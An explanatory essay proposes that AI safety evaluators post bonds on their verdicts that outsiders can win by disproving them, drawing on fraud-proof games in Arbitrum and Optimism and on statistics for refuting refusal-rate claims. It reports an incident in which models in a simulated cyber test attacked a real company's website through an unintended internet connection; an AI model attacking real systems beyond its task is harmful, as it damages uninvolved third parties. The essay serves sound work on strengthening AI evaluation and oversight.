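# Rewarding outsiders who prove an AI safety evaluation was wrong

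## Why AI safety evaluations go wrong and what the proposed remedy is

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, what it will agree to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A typical one measures whether a model can break into a computer network, or how often it refuses to help someone who asks for a weapon. The companies that build the most capable models (the developers) run many such tests themselves. In a third-party evaluation, an outside evaluator runs the tests or reviews the developer's evidence and reports the result. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public rely on that report because they cannot inspect the model. But the developer usually pays the evaluator or gives it access to the model, and an evaluator that wrongly declares a model safe loses little.

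Under one proposed remedy, the evaluator or the developer posts a bond on the evaluation's verdict. Outsiders then have a fixed period to dispute the verdict, and whoever proves it wrong receives a share of the bond. No AI evaluator appears to run the whole scheme, but its parts exist in American fraud law, in the bounties that software firms pay for reports of security flaws, and in optimistic rollups, which process transactions off the main blockchain and accept the reported result unless someone disputes it in time.

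### Who commissions an evaluation, and on what terms

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a strong third-party evaluation as one in which outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against standards. Most third-party work falls well short of that and relies on public information and products. When developers do give outsiders more access, Brundage and colleagues write, they use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

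Some evaluators publish the terms they work under. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes notes on its own independence. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, it was unpaid and had ten business days of access for its own tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. A review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had more restrictive terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, and that it redacted nothing. Other evaluators are businesses. Irregular, a security company,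 says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it tests unreleased models for its customers, the leading AI labs, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the client. Even an unpaid evaluator faces this pressure, because it has little to evaluate if it loses access. The pressure favors leniency, since a harsh verdict may lose the evaluator its next engagement, while a lenient one that later proves wrong will at most do some damage to its reputation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic accepts part of this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company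 they judge and should not depend on it financially. It has also begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, though it still decides who gets that access.

None of this proves that any particular verdict was biased. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic even though it depends on Anthropic for evidence, and most of the recent errors look like ordinary mistakes.

### Five ways to be wrong

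The simplest fault in an evaluation is a bad test item. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. It measures ability rather than safety, but judgments about what a model could do rest on tests of this kind. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark, second reviews of a sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, and Epoch already had a program that paid for error reports. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be careful.

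Both figures were far too low. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on June 12, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. Epoch's own review found these errors about a year and a half after Epoch announced the benchmark and its error bounty. Outsiders were badly placed to find them because only twelve of the problems are public.

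Test data can also be contaminated, meaning that the model has seen the answers in training, even though the items themselves may be sound. EVMBench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such programs, pointed out that most of the benchmark's 120 flaws came from audit reports published in 2024 and 2025. The best-scoring models had training data running to the middle of 2025 or later, and that data probably included the reports. Turning off web access during the test doesn't prevent this kind of contamination.

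OpenZeppelin then checked a subset of items too recent for the models to have memorized, and found four flaws labeled "high-severity" that no attacker could exploit. One supposed theft required numbers to wrap around below zero, which the programming language has blocked by default since an earlier version. OpenZeppelin mentions no client or reward. It was developing its own AI security tools, which gave it a commercial reason to look for errors and is also a reason to check its findings.

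How much contamination matters depends on the claim being tested. Memorized answers make a model look more skilled, so in a test of dangerous abilities they make the result err toward caution. But in a test of refusals, a model that has trained on the test prompts looks safer than it is.

A test can also run under conditions that differ from its description. In one of Irregular's cyber tests, a model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database inside a simulated network. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The fictional company's name matched a real domain, and in a handful of runs models from several developers attacked the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, which made the problem hard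 to spot. Irregular worked on the issue with one customer and notified OpenAI on July 29.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had an incident in the same month that looked similar but had a different cause. It had deliberately given the agents internet access but, according to OpenAI, had not told them how they could use it. The institute's own monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began. Both incidents illustrate how far a test can depart from its written description before the people running it notice, though neither shows by itself that a verdict about a model was false.

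The evidence that evaluators put in too little effort is thinner. An evaluator who does not work hard to draw out a model's abilities will miss some of them, and the results will not show that any were missed. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, a forum post, describes a possible case in Anthropic's assessment of its own model Opus 5. The model matched or beat Mythos 5, which was rated stronger, on nearly every automated biology and chemistry benchmark. Anthropic skipped the tests that need human participants for lack of time, and relied partly on an early version of the model. Mahajan agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected to the reasoning.

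Sound tests can still lead to an overstated conclusion. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The factor mattered because Anthropic had tied an early warning threshold to the pace of research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. In this case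 the developer made the faulty statement, and the evaluator acted much as a challenger would.

In the published accounts, nobody earned a reward for finding any of these errors. That does not show rewards are unnecessary, because somebody already had a reason to look for these errors and publish them, and nobody can count the errors that went unfound or unpublished. Outsiders could also have done more in some cases than in others. EVMBench is open, so any competent outsider could have repeated OpenZeppelin's work, but a reward would not have given outsiders access to Irregular's logs or Anthropic's private report.

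### The remedy in five steps

1. Attest. The evaluator signs an attestation, a specific statement about what a test of the model showed. This already departs from current practice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.
2. Bond. The evaluator or the developer locks up a sum of money, the bond, behind the attestation.
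3. Wait. The attestation stays provisional for a fixed challenge period.
4. Challenge. During that period anyone outside the evaluator and the developer may test the attestation. A challenger who believes it is wrong files a dispute and puts down a deposit.
5. Settle. An adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel, a court or a program, decides the dispute. If the challenger wins, the party that posted the bond forfeits it, and the challenger recovers the deposit and takes a set share of the bond. If the challenger loses, the deposit is gone. If nobody wins a challenge in time, the attestation becomes final and the bond goes back to its owner.

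The bond is meant to make the evaluator more careful before anyone files a dispute. An evaluator with doubts can test more thoroughly, narrow the statement, or decline to sign. The reward gives outsiders a reason to check evaluations, which they otherwise have to do at their own expense.

### Where the parts come from

The idea of paying outsiders to find faults in AI systems predates the idea of paying them to find faults in safety evaluations. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others, argued for "bias and safety bounties" modeled on the rewards that software firms pay for security flaws. Patrick Levermore's *AI Safety Bounties* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) turned the idea into program designs. In the design Levermore ranked highest, an independent organization defines thresholds for dangerous behavior, and members of the public win up to $1 million for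 getting a publicly available model to cross one. A contestant could win by demonstrating capabilities beyond those the developer's existing testers had revealed, which is very close to paying outsiders for proof that an evaluator missed something. Levermore also saw bounties as a check on biased testing, since salaried testers may be judging their own employer.

The precedent at the time was discouraging. In 2022 OpenAI ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT, received 1,500 entries and gave 20 winners $500 each in credits. One researcher told Levermore that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, and mostly blamed the contest's design.

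The software engineer Breslav (2023) then sketched a market in evaluations. In notes that are little more than a list, he called for open competition among evaluators before a model's release and a bounty proportional to the model's training cost, with the developer covering the costs. By scaling the reward to the model, he anticipated the question of how large a bond should be. But his evaluators, like those in Levermore's designs, stake nothing on their own verdicts. Brundage and colleagues (2026) addressed that gap by proposing an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under their proposal, an official overseer would punish bad auditing, whereas the bond relies on any outsider who comes forward.

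The bond comes from blockchain engineering, and several recent papers apply it to AI. In *EigenAI* (2026), an operator who runs a model for others stakes money on the output. If someone disputes the output, a committee runs the computation again, and if at least two thirds of its votes go against the operator, the challengers and the committee share the stake. The committee only has to check whether two outputs match byte for byte, which is far easier than judging whether a model is safe. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a testing platform that would confiscate the collateral of people who contribute malicious tests and pay it to honest contributors. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) applies the idea to published writing. An author posts a bond on an article's accuracy, a challenger must match it in full, and a jury decides the dispute.

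*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) comes closest to the whole scheme. Teams post capital, run a set of benchmarks on a model and publish records they cannot later change. A team might claim that a model rejects prohibited content, and challengers profit if they can show that it does not. The paper describes this as one application of a general design and does not report a trial of it.

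### A running example

Suppose an evaluator attests that a model refuses at least 99% of a defined class of dangerous requests. To refute this, a challenger has to show that the refusal rate across the class is below 99%. One answered request is not enough, since the claim allows the model to answer up to one in a hundred. The figures below are invented and stay the same throughout.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
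|---|---|---|
| Bond | B | $1,000,000 |
| Challenger's share of a forfeited bond | α | 50% |
| Challenge period | | 60 days |
| Challenger's cost of checking and carrying through a dispute | c | $40,000 |
| Challenger's deposit | s | $10,000 |
| Evaluator's cost of answering a challenge | | $60,000 |

A successful challenger receives $500,000 and the deposit back, for a net gain of $460,000 after the cost of checking. An unsuccessful challenger loses $50,000. The evaluator pays $60,000 to answer a challenge even when its attestation is right. If a challenger proves the attestation wrong, the party that posted the bond loses the full $1,000,000. The half that the challenger does not receive must go to someone else, such as a fund that pays adjudicators, because returning it to the party that posted the bond would reduce the penalty for a false attestation to $500,000.

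## How optimistic rollups settle a disputed claim

A blockchain is a public record that many independent computers keep in agreement. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs. Every computer that checks the record repeats every step of those programs, so users don't have to trust any single operator, but this makes computing on Ethereum slow and expensive. A rollup instead runs users' transactions on its own machines, then publishes a compressed copy of them on Ethereum with a statement of the result, such as how much money each account now holds.

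Ethereum stores these transactions without running them, so nothing on Ethereum shows whether the stated result is right. Some rollups attach a mathematical proof to every result, which can be expensive to produce. Optimistic rollups post the result without a proof, and Ethereum repeats a small part of the work only if someone disputes the result in time. According to Ceresa and Sánchez in *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, the design is safe as long as at least one honest party with enough resources is watching.

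On Arbitrum One, a rollup built by Offchain Labs, someone posts a result about every hour. According to Arbitrum's documentation, a user who moves money back to Ethereum receives it only after a result that covers the withdrawal becomes final. If a false result became final, a user could withdraw other people's money. The Ethereum account that backs Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion in October 2024.

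### One dispute, step by step

Arbitrum One has used a protocol called BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) to settle disputes since February 12, 2025. The protocol treats a computation as a chain of states, each a complete snapshot of the machine (Alvarez, Arneson et al., *BoLD*, 2024). Each step turns one state into the next. Everyone agrees on the starting state and on the rule for taking a step.

To post a result, a proposer runs the transactions, states the final snapshot and locks up a bond. Arbitrum recommends a bond of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency), based on what an extra week's delay would cost users. The proposer also posts a fingerprint of the whole run, a short code calculated from all the snapshots in order. The code changes if any snapshot does. Anyone can run the same transactions and calculate the fingerprint. A checker who gets a different one posts a rival result with its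 own fingerprint and bond.

The two sides now agree about the start of the run and disagree about its end. To find where the disagreement begins, they compare their snapshots at the midpoint. If the snapshots match, the disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. They then repeat the comparison on that half.

Suppose the run has 1,024 steps and the proposer's machine makes an error at step 700, so every snapshot it produces from that step on is false.

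| Halving | Snapshot compared | Do the sides agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

After ten halvings, the sides agree on snapshot 699 and disagree on snapshot 700. One of them submits the data needed to run step 700, and Ethereum runs only that step. The result can match only one of the two claims. The proposer loses the bond, and the protocol can use forfeited money to cover the honest side's costs.

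Neither side can win by stalling. Each claim has a timer that runs only while the claim has no rival, and the result that builds up enough unopposed time wins. If one side stops answering, the other side's timer keeps running.

A computation a thousand times longer needs only about ten more halvings. BoLD allows for disputes over as many as 2^69 steps (roughly 590 billion billion), which 69 halvings would reduce to one. But no proposer could calculate the codes needed to fingerprint that many snapshots, so BoLD works at several levels of detail. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of a run of 2^55 steps. At the upper level, the sides fingerprint only one snapshot in every 2^25 (about 34 million), which leaves about a billion to process. Halving then isolates one stretch of 34 million steps. The sides fingerprint every snapshot in that stretch and start halving again.

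Arbitrum narrows a dispute through three levels, which it compares to looking for the difference between two measuring sticks, first by the centimeter, then by the millimeter, and so on. On Arbitrum One, the levels are blocks of transactions, long runs of machine steps, and single steps. The sides must post additional, smaller bonds to take the dispute to each lower level.

### Why the challenge period lasts a week

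Alvarez and colleagues estimate that the moves in a dispute take several hours if nothing interferes. Most of the seven days is a safeguard in case an attacker stops the honest side's moves from reaching Ethereum. L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, gives the usual breakdown in its *Stage 1 update*. If a majority of the parties that run Ethereum censored challenges, the rest of the community would need about six days to notice, agree on a new version of the chain that excludes the censors, and switch to it. That leaves one day to file the challenge and complete the dispute.

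A dispute can take another seven days, because the attacker may block moves during it. If someone posts a rival result at the last moment of the first week, the outcome may not be final until day fourteen. Everyone withdrawing money has to wait, including users not involved in the dispute.

L2BEAT reports that Arbitrum One's challenge period is actually 6 days and 8 hours, because it was set in blocks when Ethereum was assumed to add one every 13 seconds, and the interval later fell to 12. Arbitrum's *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, adds a two-day grace period after a dispute, during which the Security Council, a group with emergency powers, can step in. Two challenge periods plus the grace period come to nearly fifteen days. L2BEAT has also cut the minimum challenge period for rollups that still have such a council from seven days to five. It allows one day for an attacker who bribes the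 parties that choose which transactions go into a block, and four for network failures.

The one-week window is a poor guide to how long an AI evaluation should stay open to challenge, because checking a rollup's result means rerunning a program, which validators do continuously. A challenger to the 99% refusal claim in the running example would have to get access to the model, write test requests, run them and grade the answers, which would take up most of the 60 days. But the window for an evaluation can be set the way rollup designers set theirs, by adding up the time needed to check the result, argue the dispute, and get past someone trying to obstruct the challenge.

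### Why a claim belongs to a history and not to a person

Arbitrum's earlier protocol, from 2020, settled disputes through duels between two named parties. Each party committed only to a final snapshot, so a dishonest party could post the correct one, deliberately give a false midpoint, and lose. Its defeat proved that it had cheated, even though the result it had defended was true. In *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, Coutinho (2024) writes of this method that "it doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars". Coutinho works on Cartesi, a competing rollup project whose first protocol had the same fault.

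Honest parties could not rely on one another under those rules, so each had to post its own bond and dispute claims separately. An attacker could also use several accounts to stage duels and lose them as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that an attacker with N accounts could delay a result by about 2N challenge periods, or about twenty weeks with ten accounts. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed list of slightly more than ten known parties take part.

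BoLD closes the loophole by requiring every midpoint to match a fingerprint of the whole run, so only one midpoint can be given for each claim. If the claim is true, all its midpoints are true, so it no longer matters who makes the next move. In Arbitrum's example, Alice starts defending the correct result and goes offline, and Charlie finishes the defense without speaking to her. Arbitrum could then drop its list and let anyone post or dispute a result.

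When BoLD launched, Offchain Labs said that a single honest validator could protect the network against any number of attackers, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*. This requires the validator to have enough money. Coutinho objects that a much richer attacker could open more disputes than honest parties can afford to answer, and that even a tenfold cost advantage for the defense is too little when billions of dollars are at stake. Arbitrum accepts that the guarantee depends on resources. It sets its bonds so that an attack costs several times as much as the defense, and it lets strangers pool money to post a bond.

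A bonded AI evaluation would need a similar rule. If one failed challenge made an attestation final, a friend of the evaluator could file a weak challenge early and lose it. Other challengers should be able to take over a dispute or bring better evidence until the challenge period ends.

### Optimism's version

Optimism, Arbitrum's closest competitor, also halves a dispute until one step remains and has Ethereum run that step. It differs mainly in how players stake and earn money. According to Optimism's *Bond Incentives*, every move needs its own bond, which rises by about 9.5% with each level of depth. At the fee level the design assumes, the bond starts at 0.08 ether and reaches 60 ether at the maximum depth of 73. If a move is wrong, its bond goes to the player who countered it. If several players countered it, the bond goes to the one who found the earliest point of disagreement. Someone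 who joins halfway through can therefore earn money by correcting a single false move.

Optimism's rules let a player open with a correct claim and then supply false midpoints, according to L2BEAT's *BOB*, a profile of a smaller rollup that runs on Optimism's software. BoLD prevents such moves, whereas Optimism only makes them costly.

Optimism also lets people override the game's result. Winners usually wait about seven days for their money, and during that time the system's owner can take back bonds that the game awarded to the wrong player. The operators can also void a game and refund every bond.

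### The record so far

One of Arbitrum's co-founders said in September 2023 that nobody had yet challenged a result on its main network. In 2025, Ceresa and Sánchez still knew of no dispute that had ever taken place on Arbitrum or on similar rollups such as Optimism. Their statement comes from a footnote in a paper about formal proofs, not from a survey, but no report of a real dispute seems to have appeared since.

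Developers have run disputes on test networks, where the tokens have no monetary value. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* traces one of them from the block level down to a single step. Optimism ran its dispute system on a test network from March 2024, and every dispute there ended correctly, according to Optimism's *Protocol Upgrade #7*.

That practice did not reveal every fault. Optimism opened its dispute system to everyone on June 10, 2024, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* (2024). Before then, its users had trusted the operators to post correct results. About two months later, the Optimism Foundation returned to a restricted system after three outside audits found flaws, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024).

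Mofi's *Upgrade Proposal #10* explains that two of the flaws were highly severe on the scale Optimism uses when it pays outsiders for reporting flaws. One might have let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the virtual machine that settles the last step, though Optimism's engineers doubted this was possible in practice. The other let an attacker defeat a true result. If the result covered the chain up to block 13, the attacker could answer with a valid record up to block 14, and the game would treat the mismatch as an error. Nobody had exploited either flaw, but the switch canceled all pending withdrawals. A user who had started one six days before the repair would wait thirteen days in total. The proposal scheduled the repair and the return to open challenges for September 2024.

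Optimism has since disclosed more flaws. Its *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes transactions with inputs so large that nobody could have proved the disputed step on Ethereum. An attacker would have needed about 300 ether in bonds to exploit these flaws, and nobody did. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* reports that an audit in January 2026 found faults in a backup version of the proof system, and that the last affected operator had installed the fix by late March.

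The dispute system on BOB, the smaller rollup, stopped working while nobody was using it. In December 2025 a software bug forced BOB's operators to settle one result by hand, and in September 2026 they went back to restricting challenges. According to L2BEAT's October 2026 profile, the dispute system is "deployed but is not functional". The program meant to settle disputes was older than the chain's current software and could not process its new blocks, so no dispute could end correctly. The bond for posting a result was zero, and BOB held about $75 million of users' money at the time.

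Some rollups are moving away from unproved results. On Base, the rollup of the exchange Coinbase, proposers now supply a proof from secure hardware or cryptography with each result, and challengers answer with proofs of their own. L2BEAT encourages all optimistic rollups to consider mathematical proofs, partly because they would make withdrawals faster.

### Whether silence means deterrence

Ceresa and Sánchez think disputes should never happen, because a player who lies will be caught and lose money, so a rational player doesn't lie. They call the games "deterrent mechanisms never to be played". They assume that the honest side has enough money and can reach Ethereum, and that the liar has nothing to gain elsewhere. Someone who had bet heavily on a fall in the rollup's currency, for example, might be happy to lose a bond.

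The record fits their argument, but it fits other explanations about as well. For most of its history Arbitrum admitted only known parties, who had reputations to protect whether or not they posted bonds. Optimism had no working dispute system before June 2024. On both rollups, people can also overrule the dispute game. Optimism calls its power to void games "a strong deterrent", which suggests an attacker may have more to fear from the operators than from a challenger.

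A lack of disputes also does not show that the dispute process works. An attacker could have defeated a true result on Optimism in the summer of 2024, and BOB's system could not have settled any dispute in October 2026. A user who saw only that no disputes had occurred could not have distinguished either system from one that worked but had never been needed.

The lack of challenges is better evidence about the results themselves, because anyone who has kept the published transactions can rerun them after the challenge period and find a false result that became final. Outsiders often can't do this with an AI evaluation because the prompts, logs and model are private. If nobody challenges an attestation in 60 days, it may be right, or outsiders may have had no way to test it. Operators of such a scheme would learn more by planting a few false attestations and checking whether challengers and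 adjudicators dealt with them correctly.

### What an AI evaluation has in common with a rollup

A rollup's dispute system relies on public inputs, exact reproducibility, a neutral machine to decide the dispute, and automatic seizure of bonds. The seizure is the easiest to copy. An evaluator could place its bond in escrow, with a bank or in a blockchain program, to be released once the adjudicator rules. But the seizure would be only as sound as the ruling, and even Optimism holds the money for a week so that people can correct a mistake.

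Public inputs are rarer in AI evaluations. Everyone who follows a rollup can see every transaction and work out the correct result themselves. An open benchmark comes close if the model is also free to download. But evaluators often keep test items secret so that developers cannot train on them, and the developer usually controls the model.

Rollups also depend on the same transactions always producing the same result. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide to the protocol, concludes from this that only one history can be correct. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Two honest testers could measure refusal rates of 99.1% and 98.9% on the same model. Operators can remove much of the randomness, as EigenAI's byte-for-byte comparison requires, but only if they control the software and hardware and keep the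 same version of the model.

The referee is the hardest part to replace. Ethereum can settle a disputed step by running it, because the machine's rules fully determine the result. No comparable rule determines whether a vague or partial answer to a dangerous request counts as a refusal, or whether the test requests fairly represent the class named in the attestation. A person, a panel, or a fallible program has to decide these questions.

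Halving could still reduce the judging required. Suppose the evaluator published a fingerprint of 1,024 graded answers, and a challenger who could read the answers reached a different total. By comparing running totals, the two sides could use ten halvings to find one answer they had graded differently, and the adjudicator would have to read only that answer. But a single misgraded answer would rarely settle the dispute. One wrong step makes a rollup's result false, while a claim of at least 99% allows the model to answer ten of the 1,024 requests. The adjudicator would have to judge the disputed answers until there were enough rulings to show whether the claim held. Halving cannot help if the challenger's complaint is that the model had seen the test in training, that the test ran under the wrong conditions, or that the conclusion went further than the data, and most of the known errors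 are of these kinds.

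## What an evaluation must state before anyone can prove it wrong

A rollup's proposer states a result that is either right or wrong. Reports on AI models are rarely that definite, because they mix records of what a program produced with estimates of how a model behaves in general and opinions about how dangerous it is. A challenger would need different evidence against each kind of claim.

### Records, statistics and judgments

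The simplest claim is that a particular script, run on a particular model with particular settings, gave a score of, say, 99.2%. A challenger can disprove it by rerunning the script and getting a different score, but needs every setting the evaluator used. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, notes that auditors cannot always measure how much a fault changed a score, in some cases because they cannot reconstruct the original configuration.

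An accurate record can also mislead. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for checking safety benchmarks. On one test, it could read only 44% of a model's answers and had marked the other 56% as wrong. Anyone who reran the program would have reproduced the faulty score, so a bond on the record alone would not pay anyone who found the fault.

A statistical claim, such as the 99% refusal rate in the running example, covers many requests that nobody has tried. To disprove it, a challenger has to draw new requests from the same class and find more failures than chance would explain. Absolute claims are easier to refute. If an evaluator attests that a model cannot produce working malware, one reproducible success disproves the claim.

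A judgment such as "the model poses low risk to critical infrastructure" is the hardest kind of claim to disprove. Even a serious incident would not contradict it, because a low risk is still a risk. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use this example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* and observe that developers usually describe the method behind such claims vaguely and rely on internal testers. They distinguish descriptive claims, which report a result, from normative ones, which assert that a model is safe enough. They judge that the most important claims are the ones outsiders are least able to reproduce.

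A challenger can still dispute the facts behind a judgment if the evaluator has listed them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. An evaluator could post a bond on conditions like these without posting one on the judgment itself.

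### What the attestation has to fix

A failure rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to draw out harmful behavior, how they score answers, which attackers they have in mind and how they choose prompts (Kaur 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Two testers who make different choices can get different rates from the same model, and both can be right. The attestation therefore has to specify these choices before anyone disputes the result. For the running example, it might read as follows.

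| Detail | What the attestation might say |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release and its settings, which the developer keeps available for 60 days |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters on; a flagged request always gets a standard refusal |
| Prompt population | English requests in the defined class, drawn by a published procedure |
| Grader | A named program and rubric; a partial answer counts as a failure |
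| Attempts | One per prompt, in a new conversation |
| Threshold | At least 99% refused, with a stated number of failures that disproves the claim |
| Effort | Plain requests only, with no attempt to trick the model |

Current practice often doesn't meet the requirement in the first row. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

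The number of attempts allowed per prompt can greatly change a result. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting an answer, a challenger who tries every prompt ten times will get an answer to nearly 10% of the prompts.

Testing effort matters most for claims about what a model cannot do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attacked a simulated network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. An evaluator who tested a model at 10 million tokens and attested that it "cannot" complete an attack could lose the bond to a challenger with a larger budget. The claim would have been true if the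 evaluator had limited it to the budget tested.

Evaluators also need to settle their analysis choices before they see any results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists 29 choices an analyst can make and reports that the scoring method alone could create or reverse a finding. The paper calls registering such choices in advance "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

### How many failures disprove a 99% claim

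Suppose a challenger draws 1,000 fresh prompts from the population in the attestation and the model answers 20 of them. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the challenger would expect 10 failures. The number would vary from one sample to the next, and the binomial formula gives the chance of seeing 20 or more:

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ (from k = 20 to 1,000) C(1000, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(1000 − k) ≈ 0.0033

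Chance alone would produce a result this bad about 0.3% of the time. For a single challenger testing a single claim, that is strong evidence that the attestation is wrong.

A rule for settling disputes needs a cutoff for how many failures refute a claim. Suppose an evaluator claims that a system fails at most 1% of the time. If the rule may wrongly reject a true claim at most 1% of the time, a challenger needs at least 19 failures in 1,000 trials. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident before signing the claim should have seen no more than 4 failures in a test of the same size. A result of 5 to 18 failures neither supports the claim to that standard nor refutes it. An evaluator who signs after seeing 12 failures has therefore made a poorly supported claim that a challenger may be unable to disprove. The rules could close part of this gap by requiring the evaluator to publish its own failure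 count.

These figures assume a perfect grader. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, as claimed, but the grading program mistakes 1 refusal in 100 for an answer. It will then report about 20 failures in 1,000, half of them false, and an honest evaluator will probably lose. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to test a model's failure rate with an imperfect automated grader by adjusting the cutoff to allow for the grader's mistakes. For this to work, both sides have to use the same grader and know how often it errs. They would usually measure its error rate by comparing a sample of its grades with human ones.

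Rare failures are far harder to test for. With 95% confidence, 299 prompts without a failure rule out a 1% failure rate, but ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur calculates that if harmful answers are rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the true rate is half the feared one. A challenger would also need about a million prompts to test a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 as well as 1,000 prompts can test a claim of 1 in 100. A bond on such a claim would give outsiders little reason to test it, however large the reward.

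### When many challengers test the same claim

A large reward should attract many challengers, which makes it more likely that at least one will reject a true claim by mistake. If 100 challengers independently test a true claim, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A single challenger can get the same effect by testing 100 batches of prompts in private and submitting only the worst result.

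The simplest fix is a stricter threshold. Dividing the permitted 1% by the number of challengers gives each test a 0.01% chance of a false rejection, which brings the total chance back to about 1%. But a stricter threshold also makes false claims harder to disprove. The table shows what happens if the model's true failure rate is 2%, twice the claimed rate.

| What a challenger must find | Chance that at least one of 100 challengers defeats a true claim | Chance that one challenger catches a model that fails 2% of the time |
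|---|---|---|
| 19 failures in 1,000 prompts | 50% | 62% |
| 25 failures in 1,000 prompts | Under 1% | 15% |
| 53 failures in 3,000 prompts | Under 1% | 84% |
| 19 failures in 1,000, then 44 in a fresh 3,000 | Under 1% | 61% |

(The first row gives 50% rather than 63% because failures come in whole numbers, and a cutoff of 19 rejects a true claim 0.7% of the time.)

The last row describes a confirmatory run. The challenger's own result leads only to a second test, which someone independent runs once on prompts that neither side has seen. If the first result came from a lucky batch, or one the challenger picked from many, the second test is unlikely to repeat it. This rule catches about as many false claims as the lenient first rule, and nobody pays for the larger second test unless the smaller first one finds a problem.

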